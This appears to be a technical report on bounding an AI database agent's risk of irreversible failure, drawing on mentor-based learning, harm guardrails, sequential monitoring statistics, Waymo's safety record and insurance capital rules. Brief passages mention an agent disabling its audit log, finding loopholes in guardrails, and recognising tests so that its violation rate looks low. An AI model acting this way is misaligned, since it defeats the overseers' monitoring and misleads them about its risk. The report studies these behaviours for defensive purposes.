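Suppose the database agent finds a corrupted index, caused by either a failing disk or a software bug, and the last good backup will soon expire. Diagnosis takes three hours, and the repair then takes two hours for the disk or five for the bug, so the agent may need up to eight hours. Alternatively, it can spend four hours moving to a standby server with different disks and older software. A two-hour restore then works for either fault, for a total of six hours.

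The smallest sufficient budget is therefore six hours. With seven hours left, an agent that starts with a diagnosis will lose the backup if the cause is the bug, and in that case it would have done better not to investigate.

When tests are unreliable, Guo and Wang prove a lower limit on the evidence the agent needs to tell two faults apart. Let g be the chance that the agent stops in a situation where one plan works for both. The evidence has to be at least

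kl(1 − δ − g, δ), where kl(x, y) = x log(x/y) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − y))

and the limit is zero once g reaches 1 − 2δ. With δ = 10%, the agent needs at least 1.76 units of evidence if g is 0, 0.31 if g is 50%, and none if g is 80% or more. Suppose each look at the logs points to the right fault 70% of the time, which provides 0.34 units. The agent then needs an average of at least 5.2 looks in the first case and 0.9 in the second. These are minimums, and the agent may need more.

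Guo and Wang tested a planner based on these ideas on simulated service outages and on a simulated robot with hidden damage. They required a failure rate of at most 10% for every possible fault, and the planner met this limit in all four test settings. Its recovery score for the worst fault exceeded that of the best competitor that also met the limit by 0.007 to 0.351. One competitor recovered more often when the robot also suffered random losses of resources, but it failed 32% of the time on its worst fault.

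To check that homogenizing caused the improvement, the researchers replaced the homogenizing actions with others that cost the same but didn't make one plan work for several faults. The score fell by 0.12 to 0.34, exactly as much as when they removed the homogenizing actions. This is good evidence that the planner didn't benefit merely from having more options. But the simulations are simple, and the planner needs good estimates of what each action does and a complete list of possible faults, whereas a real outage may have a cause that nobody listed.

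### When one failure is fatal

The survival bandit offers no protection against a single fatal failure, because its theorems assume that no loss exceeds one unit. A larger contractor fund doesn't make an irreversible loss less likely. Marco and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases and recommend their algorithm only where failures are undesirable but not safety-critical.

The damage budget of Castellano and colleagues works for fatal failures if M is zero, because the agent then takes only actions that can't lead to damage. But the agent has to know which actions are safe before it starts. If it followed the rule of dropping an action after its first damage, it would learn this from the fatal failure itself. It can learn this from a test copy only if the copy reproduces the fatal result often enough for the agent to see it.

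Guo and Wang's approach can also handle a fatal failure, since it is designed to avoid outcomes like losing the last good backup. When actions are predictable and there is enough time, the exact calculation rules out that loss. When tests are unreliable, the planner only limits its probability, and the 10% limit in their experiments is 20 times the 0.5% that the database company accepts for a whole year. In both cases, someone has to tell the agent in advance which faults are possible and which recovery plans work, because it can't safely find out by trial and error.

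## Learning with a mentor when no irreversible failure is acceptable

With a mentor, nobody has to list every danger in advance. When the database agent doesn't know whether a command is safe, it can ask an administrator. If it always asks, it is as safe as the administrator but saves them no work. Under some conditions, it can ask about a shrinking share of tasks and still be almost as safe, although the total number of questions may be very large.

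### The product objective

In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the agent looks at the current situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who chooses the action for it. The agent tries to maximise its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period, which is the product of its chances at each task. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the same period minus its own.

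The agent never observes these chances. This is realistic, because a command with a one in 1,000 chance of destroying the database usually looks harmless when someone runs it. The agent can learn only from the mentor's answers.

The agent has two goals as the planned number of tasks, T, grows. The share of tasks on which it asks should go to zero, and so should its total regret. A small average is not enough, as we can see with T = 10,000:

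- If the hazard per task is 1/√T, or 0.01, the average goes to zero as T grows. But the chance of surviving all 10,000 tasks is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10⁴⁴.
- If the hazard per task is 1/(T√T), or 0.000001, the hazards add up to 1/√T, or 0.01, and the agent survives with probability 99%.

The total can shrink when the agent has more tasks to do, because the agent chooses its settings to suit T and is more careful on every task when it plans to do more of them.

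### Local generalization

To ask less often, the agent has to apply the mentor's old answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues describe each situation by n numbers, such as the size of a table and the age of its last backup, and assume that

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

Here m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a in situation x, and L is a constant. The paper calls this condition local generalization. If L is 1 and two situations are 0.001 apart, copying the mentor's action from one to the other changes the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.001.

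Without an assumption like this, a single wrong action could be certain to cause a catastrophe, even in a situation that looked familiar. The agent would then have to avoid every mistake, and Plaut and colleagues prove that it can't guarantee this if it rarely asks the mentor for help.

### Why rare questions fail in general

Even with local generalization, the worst-case regret approaches 1 for any agent that asks the mentor for help in a share of time steps that goes to zero. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor never would.

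The proof uses a mentor whose choices follow no pattern. Suppose the only relevant number is how full the disk is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Divide this scale into 10,000 equal sections and toss a coin for each to decide which of two commands is safe there. The other command is harmless at the edges of the section and riskiest in the middle, where it causes a catastrophe once in 20,000 uses. This setup satisfies local generalization with L = 1.

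The agent learns nothing about other sections from the mentor's answer in one. If it asks 1,000 questions over a million tasks, it therefore has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. It takes about 450,000 wrong actions, with an average hazard of one in 40,000. The hazards add up to about 11, so the agent's probability of surviving is about one in 77,000.

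The agent could ask about every section if there were fewer than 1,000, and if there were a million, each wrong guess would carry so little risk that the agent would survive with probability at least 61%. The proof therefore uses a number of sections that grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than T.

### When the agent can become self-sufficient

The positive theorem requires the mentor's policy to belong to a class of policies that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. For example, a class might contain the rules "archive the logs when the disk is more than c% full", with one rule for each c. At any single disk level, some rules archive the logs and others don't. But no rule archives them at one level (say 50%)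 and doesn't at a higher one (say 70%), so the VC dimension is 1.

A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are spread out, meaning no group of situations comes up more than 1/σ times as often as it would under a uniform distribution. If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes such an adversary can force on the best learner. The disk rules have an infinite Littlestone dimension because the adversary can keep choosing levels between the highest known "refuse" and the lowest known "archive".

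The algorithm works as follows:

1. Before starting, the agent replaces the class with a finite list of policies that approximates it, and gives each the same weight.
2. At each task, it asks the mentor with a small fixed probability and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
3. Otherwise, it draws a policy at random, favouring those with more weight, and looks at the action this policy recommends.
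4. It searches its record of the mentor's answers for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose that same action.
5. If even that situation is further away than a set distance, it asks the mentor and records the answer. If not, it takes the action.

The weights keep the number of mistakes low. The distance check limits the damage from each one, because the agent acts alone only if the mentor has done the same thing in a very similar situation.

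For a million tasks and n = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 mistakes and asks about 100,000 questions. Each mistake adds at most one in 10,000 to the risk, for a total of at most 1%. As the number of tasks T grows, the number of mistakes grows as T^(1/3) but the risk from each falls as T^(−2/3), so the total risk goes to zero. For general n, regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

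### Earning reward without resets

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may not do anything useful. In their 2025 extension, Plaut and colleagues add rewards and consider environments without resets, where some mistakes are permanent and the agent may never see the same situation twice. Regret is now the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, minus the agent's total. If an agent destroys the database on its tenth task, its regret therefore includes all the reward it fails to earn afterwards, as in "Heaven or Hell".

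The proof starts with an ordinary learning problem and reaches this one in three reductions. The figures below are for a million tasks with n = 1 and a Littlestone dimension of 1, and they again leave out constants and logarithms.

1. **From constant feedback to occasional feedback.** A standard algorithm that sees the mentor's answer after every task makes at most one mistake. Plaut and colleagues run it on a random sample of about 31,600 tasks, or one in 32. This multiplies the limit on mistakes by at most 32.
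2. **From few mistakes to little risk.** The agent follows this algorithm in familiar situations and asks in unfamiliar ones. "Familiar" means within 0.001 of a situation where the mentor chose the same action, so 32 mistakes add at most 3.2% to the risk.
3. **From little risk to high reward.** The algorithm stays the same. Because it never uses the hazards, the proof can let them stand for the chance that a mistake leads to a different situation from the one the mentor would have reached. If these chances add up to at most 3.2%, the agent loses at most about 3.2% of the available reward, or 31,600 tasks' worth.

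The bounds on lost reward and on questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is barely slower than T when n is large:

| Numbers needed to describe a situation (n) | Questions in a million tasks | Reward lost, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31,600 | 3.2% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 5 | 316,000 | 32% |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% |

The bounds worsen as the number of dimensions, n, grows because the agent needs a recorded answer near every situation it may meet. Spacing answers a tenth of the way apart along a line takes about ten answers, but covering ten dimensions just as closely takes about ten billion. With n = 10, the agent would have to plan for 10²² tasks before the bound limited its requests for help to a tenth of them.

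Irreversibility doesn't seem to be the main reason for this exponent. Plaut and colleagues point out that an earlier regret bound by Ortner and Ryabko has the same exponent, even though it applies to environments where the agent can recover from every mistake.

### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy had already proved a regret bound for an agent with a mentor in environments with traps. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the mentor behaves. It picks one at random, weighted by how probable each now seems, and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while. It drops hypotheses that become too improbable, and takes an action only if the mentor might take the same action under every hypothesis that remains. Otherwise, it lets the mentor choose.

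This works because Kosoy assumes that the mentor never takes an action that loses value in the long run, so anything the mentor might do is safe. If the mentor also has at least a small chance of choosing the best action, the agent approaches the best possible performance, even if the mentor is otherwise mediocre. In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the agent is only guaranteed to do almost as well as the mentor.

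For an agent that looks about a million tasks ahead, the bound on lost reward is of order 31,600 tasks' worth, and the agent delegates about 32 times. These figures leave out the number of hypotheses, N, and both grow as N^1.5. With ten hypotheses, the bound on lost reward reaches a million tasks' worth, which is the most the agent could lose. The agent can still enter a trap if bad luck makes it drop the true hypothesis.

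A mentor can violate the condition just by hesitating. If a disk is failing, for example, every delay in replacing it risks a permanent loss.

### A pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list of possible worlds, as long as the true one has some prior probability. The agent takes the worlds it currently considers most probable, in order, until their combined probability reaches β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across these worlds. It tends to defer to the mentor when the mentor might do much better, and it always defers when every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

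"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" proves that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before, even if nobody thought to forbid it. Suppose the agent has never deleted a table without a backup. Imagine a world that matches the real one until the first such deletion, after which all rewards are zero forever. No data collected before that deletion can favor the real world over the imaginary one. If β, which sets the agent's pessimism, is close enough to 1, the agent keeps the imaginary world among those it considers, so the deletion has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else or defers to the mentor.

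The probability that this protection fails is at most (1 − β)/(c × w), where w is the prior probability of the real world and c × w is the prior probability of the imaginary one. If w and c are both one in 1,000, β must be at least 99.9999995% to limit the failure probability to 0.5%. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could act alone for a while first, which would in practice make w quite large.

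The agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking for help, but the theorem doesn't bound how long this takes. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, heads earns 1, tails earns 0.5, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter admit that their agent is tractable only when the set of possible worlds is very simple.

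### Bounding the harm of each action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar idea without a mentor. It proposes a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm from each action just before the agent takes it, and blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

The problem is like that of a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. Averaging the members' estimates of the risk may understate it, because the others can outvote that member. Using the highest estimate can't understate the risk, but it could let one eccentric member block every action. The guardrail therefore uses the highest estimate among theories that are still plausible. It ranks the theories by current probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and those ranked above it.

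If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail never underestimates the risk of any action. The proof uses an argument like that of Ville's inequality to show that the true theory is unlikely ever to lose most of its initial probability. If the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a simpler rule also works once there is enough data, but the theorem doesn't specify how much is enough.

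For the database agent, the company could set δ to 0.25% and block every action with an estimated risk above 2.5 in a billion. Over a million tasks, the total risk would be at most 0.25% + 0.25% = 0.5%. If the true theory has a prior probability of one in 1,000, α has to be below 2.5 in a million. The guardrail must then consider some very improbable theories, any of which can block a harmless action.

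This happened in their experiment, where an agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 rounds and a reward above a threshold caused an explosion. The guardrail blocked almost everything when α was low, but blocked little when α was near 1, and explosions were then frequent. Even a guardrail that used the true risks let many explosions happen when it accepted a 10% risk per action, since taking that risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

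Records of harm can also be wrong. A theory that predicts harm and one that predicts recorded harm agree as long as the records are accurate. If the agent could switch off the audit log, the second theory might classify everything the agent did afterwards as harmless. With a low α, the guardrail will probably keep both theories until the records first fail, so it can block the tampering if the first theory classifies it as harm.

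In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that such estimates should improve as computing power grows, so more powerful systems could also be safer. But he also lists unsolved problems, including how to correct for errors in the learned estimates and how to stop the agent from finding loopholes in them.

### What each approach assumes

| Approach | Prior knowledge | Mentor | Computation |
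|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | A simple class of policies that includes the mentor's; distances between situations | Fixed policy; the agent approaches the mentor's level of safety | Expensive, because the agent has to list policies |
| Kosoy | A finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth | Never loses long-run value; sometimes acts optimally | Manageable only for short lists and small environments |
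| Cohen and Hutter | A prior that includes the true world and the mentor's policy | Trusted not to cause the catastrophe | Intractable in general |
| Bengio and colleagues | A prior that includes the true theory; information about harm | None | Unsolved for realistic systems |

Plaut and colleagues avoid priors over possible worlds because these are hard to compute with, but their method can also become intractable. In the 2024 algorithm, the list may need (41/ε)^d policies, where d is the VC dimension and ε is the accuracy of the approximation. With ε = 1/10,000, this is 410,000 policies for d = 1 and about 10⁵⁶ for d = 10. They note that other researchers have found ways to avoid writing out such lists, but they don't consider their algorithm ready for practical use.

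### The mentor's own mistakes

None of these guarantees makes the agent safer than its mentor. If the administrator has a 2% chance of permanently destroying data in a year, even an agent with zero regret exceeds the company's 0.5% limit.

Plaut and colleagues reply that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists. The company could also improve the mentor by adding a second administrator. If the second administrator catches nine out of ten of the first one's errors, the risk falls to 0.2%, which leaves 0.3 percentage points for the agent's regret. The 2024 algorithm could stay within that limit with n = 1 by asking about 135,000 questions instead of 100,000, if we again ignore constants and logarithms.

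### Recognising unfamiliar situations

The agent asks for help only if it notices that a situation is new. Two database tables may have nearly the same name, size and age, even though one is a spare copy and the other is the only copy. An agent that measures similarity by those three features will treat them alike, and may delete the only copy because the mentor once deleted the spare.

Plaut and colleagues reply that a good description would put such cases far apart. For the tables, the description would include whether another copy exists. The agent doesn't have to construct this description itself, but it needs accurate distances between situations. They acknowledge that this is like requiring a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has.

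Even a small error rate can create a substantial risk. If the agent meets 10,000 unfamiliar situations a year, misses 1% of them, and destroys something permanently in one in 1,000 of those it misses, its yearly risk of irreversible failure is about 10%. To reduce this to 0.1%, it could miss only one unfamiliar situation in 10,000.

### The cost of supervision

The agent asks about a smaller and smaller share of its tasks, but the total number of questions keeps growing. At one minute each, 135,000 questions take 2,250 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. The theorems also assume that the mentor's policy never changes, but an administrator who answers hundreds of questions a day may stop reading them carefully. That would make the administrator a riskier mentor and raise the agent's risk too.

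Plaut and colleagues expect the approach to suit work that people already supervise, such as surgery with a doctor present. They also suggest giving the agent a set of past decisions to learn from, so that it doesn't have to ask about every kind of situation.

If only the database agent's 100,000 deletions a year can cause permanent harm, it could simply ask the mentor about every deletion and nothing else. That would take fewer questions than the 135,000 above, and the agent would add no risk beyond the mentor's own. An algorithm that learns when to ask is more useful if dangerous actions are hard to tell from safe ones, or if there are too many dangerous actions for anyone to check.

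An agent without a mentor can decline to act in unfamiliar situations, as in Liaw and Plaut's model. Their algorithm experiments only where an error is guaranteed not to be catastrophic. If situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, its expected regret is sublinear. But they prove that sublinear regret is impossible if every situation is far from anything familiar, because the agent has no safe way to find out where acting would help.

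## Estimating the risk and watching it during use

The company's calculations depend on two numbers that it has so far assumed: how often the agent commits violations, and q, the chance that a given violation is irreversible. Violations are common, so the company can measure their rate within weeks. Measuring q is much harder, because a company that has never lost its database has no catastrophes to count.

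### The rule of three

If the agent commits n violations, the probability that none is irreversible is (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the probability that any one violation is irreversible. This falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, so observing no irreversible violations rules out any higher q with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

With 1,000 violations a year, the company needs q to be at most 5 in a million. To show this by counting, it would have to observe about 600,000 violations without an irreversible one, which would take 600 years. If one of them were irreversible, it would need about 950,000.

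A single year without a loss is almost no evidence that the risk is low. If the agent had a 90% chance of destroying the database each year, one company in ten would still have no loss in its first year. At 95% confidence, one clean year rules out only a yearly chance of ruin above 95%.

If 600 companies used the same agent under the same conditions, they could collect the evidence in one year. But counting catastrophes in live use would expose them to the risk they want to avoid. If q were exactly 5 in a million, their 600,000 violations would destroy three databases on average.

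### What driverless cars have shown

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

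Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated. The crash counts below are derived from Waymo's published percentages, and the expected number of deaths from the US average.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | 1,024 | 183 |
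| Crashes in which an airbag opened | 437 | 80 |
| Crashes with a serious or fatal injury | 58 | 3 |
| Deaths | About 3 | At least 2 |

The evidence on injuries is strong. Even if Waymo was lucky to have only three serious crashes, its true rate of such crashes is probably at least 85% lower than human drivers', provided the human figures are right.

Independent researchers also found a large reduction. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read reports of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below that of human drivers. In San Francisco the reduction was only 35%, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary by IIHS, the insurance institute that ran the study. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in that city. The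 two figures cover different crashes and years, and Waymo also adjusts the human rate for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Anyone who judges a supplier's safety record should check how it was compared with human driving as carefully as they check the number of crashes.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker, and Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its cars have also been involved in fatal crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, landed in the path of another car and died. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents, lists a January 2025 crash in San Francisco in which a speeding Tesla hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a man died. Waymo may have done nothing wrong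 in either crash, but the figure for human drivers also includes deaths regardless of fault.

With two deaths on record, Waymo's cars need to drive about 580 million miles to show that their death rate is below human drivers'. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that a man died in Dallas in August 2026 after a car knocked him into a Waymo. If there have been no other deaths, this third one raises the required distance to about 710 million miles. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it could reach that distance around August 2028, but each further death would push the date back.

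Clean records from small samples are even less informative. An earlier Waymo update reported no serious crashes in Atlanta, over a distance in which a typical driver would have had about 1.2. A car that drove just as well as a typical driver would have had a 30% chance of the same record.

Waymo's totals also combine all its software releases, which is reasonable for measuring its overall effect on safety, but the latest release could be better or worse than the average. If each release had to complete its own 275 million miles, each would need about 16 months at the current pace. The database company has the same problem whenever its supplier replaces the agent's underlying model, because the old record then comes from a different system.

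### Substitutes for counting catastrophes

**Near misses.** A near miss is a failure that gets past one safeguard before another stops it. Suppose a wrong deletion is irreversible only if the backup is missing and nobody notices the mistake within the 48-hour undo period. If the backup is missing for at most 1 in 1,000 deletions, the mistake goes unnoticed for at most 1 in 200, and the two are independent, then q is at most 5 in a million. By the rule of three, the company can support these two rates with 3,000 backup checks and 600 trials of the undo procedure, all without a failure. Supporting the limit on q directly would take 600,000 violations, none of them irreversible.

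But if the safeguards fail together, q could be as high as one in 1,000, or 200 times the estimate. At PocketOS, the command that wiped the disk also deleted the backups on it. The company should therefore test whether any single action can defeat both safeguards.

Counts of near misses also depend on what people choose to report. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million driverless miles, close to the human rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes. But the incidents include near misses and software faults and come from several places, while the mileage covers only California. US regulators also raised the threshold for reporting minor crashes in June 2025, as Teoh and colleagues explain, so a later fall in reports may not mean that driving has become safer.

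Even a well-documented near miss can be hard to interpret. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. The company says the car braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour before hitting the child. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, reports minor injuries. One analyst could count this as a success for the brakes, and another as a nearly fatal accident.

**Simulation.** Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with its software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But human drivers caused all of these crashes. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway that it wasn't qualified to use, and it stopped in a traffic lane. Understanding AI reports that a car swerving around the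 Waymo hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. A collection of human crashes is unlikely to include one like this. If the company tests its agent only on mistakes that administrators have made, it will miss the ones that only an agent would make.

**Extrapolation from smaller losses.** Waymo's injury crashes have fallen by 82% and its serious crashes by 95%. If deaths fell by 82%, there would be about 0.19 per 100 million miles, and if they fell by 95%, about 0.06. Neither extrapolation is safe, because the mix of crash types has also changed. Injury crashes at intersections are down by 96%, but rear-end ones by only 48%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the proportions of each crash type for driverless cars and human drivers, rather than how often crashes happen. The ratio of deaths to injuries for human drivers may not hold for a different mix.

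The database company also has trouble estimating large losses, because curves that fit the ordinary ones equally well can give different predictions. Suppose one failure in 100 takes more than 10 hours to repair, and one in 1,000 takes more than 30. An exponential curve and a power law can both fit these figures exactly. At 1,200 failures a year, the exponential curve predicts a repair of more than 100 hours about once in 2,600 years, and the power law predicts one about once in ten. Neither curve covers deletions that cannot be repaired.

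**Expert judgment.** Experts can combine a clean record with what they know about the system, which greatly reduces the data they need. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that q, the probability that a violation is irreversible, is one in a million, and a 10% chance that it is one in 1,000. After 5,000 violations without an irreversible one, they can almost rule out the higher value. They would then put the chance that the next violation is irreversible at about 1.8 in a million, well within the limit.

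If the experts had made the bad case milder, at one in 10,000, the same clean record would be only weak evidence against it, and the chance for the next violation would be 7.3 in a million, which is over the limit. The milder prior gives a higher estimate because 5,000 violations are enough to detect a terrible system but not a moderately bad one. The company should repeat the calculation with several bad cases, including some that its data cannot rule out.

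**Tests that the agent recognises.** Language models can sometimes tell a test from real work, for example because the customer names look invented. If the agent recognises 90% of its test tasks and commits no violations in those, the measured violation rate will be a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

The company can compare how often ordinary, repairable violations occur in the test copy and in live use. If the rate is 1 in 1,000 in tests and 3 in 1,000 live, the company shouldn't trust the tests on rarer failures either. Matching rates are reassuring but not conclusive, since the agent might behave differently only when a task looks dangerous.

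### A monitor that the company can check at any time

Suppose the company has planned for at most 1 violation per 1,000 tasks and wants to know quickly if the rate has risen to 3 per 1,000. It can keep a score that compares how well the two rates explain the results so far:

1. Start the score at 1.
2. After each violation, multiply it by 0.003/0.001, which is 3.
3. After each task without a violation, multiply it by 0.997/0.999, or about 0.998.
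4. Halt the agent if the score reaches 20.

After 500 tasks, the score depends on the number of violations as follows:

| Violations in 500 tasks | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 30 |

Four violations are therefore enough to halt the agent. Three would have halted it only if they had all come within about the first 150 tasks.

False alarms are rare because the score does not grow on average when the true rate is 1 in 1,000 or lower. At exactly 1 in 1,000, the average multiplier is 0.001 × 3 + 0.999 × 0.998, or 1 after rounding. At lower rates, it is below 1. In either case, by Ville's inequality, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%.

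This limit holds however often the company looks at the score, which isn't true of ordinary tests. If the company ran a separate test each month with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would have a 46% chance of at least one in a year. Ramdas and colleagues explain that if the higher rate is true, the logarithm of a score of this kind also grows faster on average than that of any other bet against the lower rate. If violations triple, the monitor halts the agent after an average of about 2,600 tasks, which is about a day's work and includes about eight violations.

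The monitor is much less sensitive to smaller increases. Below a rate of about 1.8 per 1,000, the score tends to shrink, so the alarm may never sound. At that rate, with q at 5 in a million, the yearly risk is 0.9%, nearly twice the company's limit. The company can make the monitor more sensitive by averaging this score with a second one designed to detect a rate of 1.5 per 1,000. The average also starts at 1, and the same 5% limit applies. The averaged score will eventually detect any constant rate above about 1.2 per 1,000.

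Another problem is that a long good record slows detection. After 100,000 tasks at the planned rate, the score is typically very close to zero. If the violation rate then tripled, the score would take about 26 days to reach 20. To avoid this delay, the company can divide the gambler's starting money into 365 equal parts and start a new score with one part each morning. It then halts the agent when all the scores and the unused money add up to 20. The chance of a false alarm during the year is still at most 5%, but the monitor detects a tripled rate in about three days.

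The guarantee requires the chance of a violation at each task to be at most 1 in 1,000, given everything that has happened before. If one faulty script causes ten violations in a row, the score rises by a factor of 59,049, even if such scripts are very rare. The company should therefore decide in advance whether to count a burst as one violation. The monitor also counts only detected violations. If the company misses half of them, a true rate of 3 per 1,000 appears to be 1.5 per 1,000, and the simple version may never sound the alarm.

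### What the exact Ville identity improves

The 5% limit is somewhat cautious, and de la Peña, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, show exactly why. The gambler's initial 1 unit is equal to the sum of four quantities:

- the threshold times the chance of reaching it
- the average amount by which the score overshoots the threshold, counting runs that never reach it as zero
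- the average loss from playing unfavourable games before reaching it
- the average value left in runs that haven't reached it

Ville's inequality ignores the last three quantities. If violations occur at exactly 1 per 1,000 tasks, the database monitor's games are fair, so the third quantity is zero. The fourth shrinks to zero over time, leaving only the overshoot. Each violation triples the score, so the score usually jumps past 20, and it averages about 29 when a false alarm occurs. The chance of a false alarm is therefore about 1/29, or 3.4%.

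The company can therefore lower the threshold from 20 to about 14 and still keep the chance of a false alarm below 5%, however long the agent runs. It would then detect a tripled rate about 275 tasks, or roughly two and a half hours, sooner.

The gain can be larger if the company commits to a fixed number of observations. In one example, de la Peña and colleagues test whether a coin lands heads 50% or 60% of the time, using at most 150 tosses. Lowering the threshold from 20 to 13.2 raises the chance of detecting the biased coin from 64% to 71%. But the 5% limit then covers only those 150 tosses, so an agent that runs indefinitely needs a threshold valid for all time.

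### Watching for precursors

A monitor that counts irreversible losses is no use to a company with one database. The first loss would only triple the score, leaving it well below 20, and even an immediate alarm would come too late. The monitor therefore has to count reversible events that might precede a catastrophe, such as deletions that the software blocked because no backup existed or that someone reversed within 48 hours.

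One example of a precursor is Waymo's cars repeatedly driving past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. Waymo issued a software fix in November 2025. A year later, the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so a monitor that counted only injured children would have missed the problem. But nobody knows how many such passes to expect for each child hit, and the problem is much more urgent if the number is 100 than if it is 100,000.

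The database company has the same difficulty with q, which can also change while the number of violations stays the same. If the backup software stops working, every deletion becomes more dangerous, but the monitor's score stays low. The company therefore needs a separate check, such as restoring a randomly chosen table every night and blocking deletions if the restoration fails.

A fall in violations can also be misleading. Suppose training eliminates half of the agent's violations, but only harmless ones such as badly built indexes. Then q doubles and the probability of catastrophe stays the same. The company should therefore score the violations that could destroy data separately.

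The company also has to decide how many violations to allow before it knows q. After 1,000 violations with none irreversible, q could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 by the rule of three. At that value, one more violation would use up 0.3 percentage points of the 0.5% limit, and a second would exceed it. To allow more than one, the company has to rely on direct tests of its backups and permissions.

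## Shared limits, insurance and capital for many agents

A company can estimate its agent's risk carefully and still be wrong. If it runs many agents, they may all fail on the same day. Insurers face both problems, which is why regulators make them hold capital.

### How insurers' capital requirements work

The limit of 0.5% a year comes from Solvency II, the EU's rules for insurers. Its central rule is that an insurer must hold enough capital to absorb its losses over the next year with 99.5% confidence (*Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, by EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority). The calculation includes the new business the insurer expects to write in that year, as well as operational and legal risks, but not bad strategy or damage to reputation.

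For existing contracts, capital has to cover only unexpected losses. Suppose an insurer expects €100 million of claims, and there is a 0.5% chance that claims will exceed €160 million. It should already have set aside the first €100 million, so its capital requirement is about €60 million.

Most of an insurer's capital is the amount by which its assets exceed its liabilities. The European Union's *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) also counts some debts, because an insurer that fails repays those lenders only after its policyholders. Guarantees and letters of credit can count too, if the supervisor approves. The directive sorts these items into three tiers by how reliably they absorb losses. More than a third of the total must come from the top tier, and less than a third may come from the bottom one. The insurer in the example therefore needs more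 than €20 million of top-tier capital, which can absorb losses at once whether or not the insurer stays in business.

The database company could sort its reserve of repair hours in the same way, because an hour from an administrator on duty tonight is worth more than an hour from a contractor who has promised to come if called.

A second, lower requirement is the level of capital below which policyholders would face an unacceptable risk if the insurer kept operating. EIOPA's *Calculation of the Minimum Capital Requirement* gives this requirement's confidence level as 85% over one year. EIOPA's *Minimum Capital Requirement* keeps the requirement between 25% and 45% of the main one, subject to a fixed minimum in euros. In the example, that range is €15 million to €27 million.

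An insurer that falls below either line has to act quickly, as EIOPA's *Non-Compliance with the Solvency Capital Requirement* and the European Union's directive explain:

| | Below the main requirement | Below the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the supervisor | Immediately, or earlier if a breach threatens within three months | The same |
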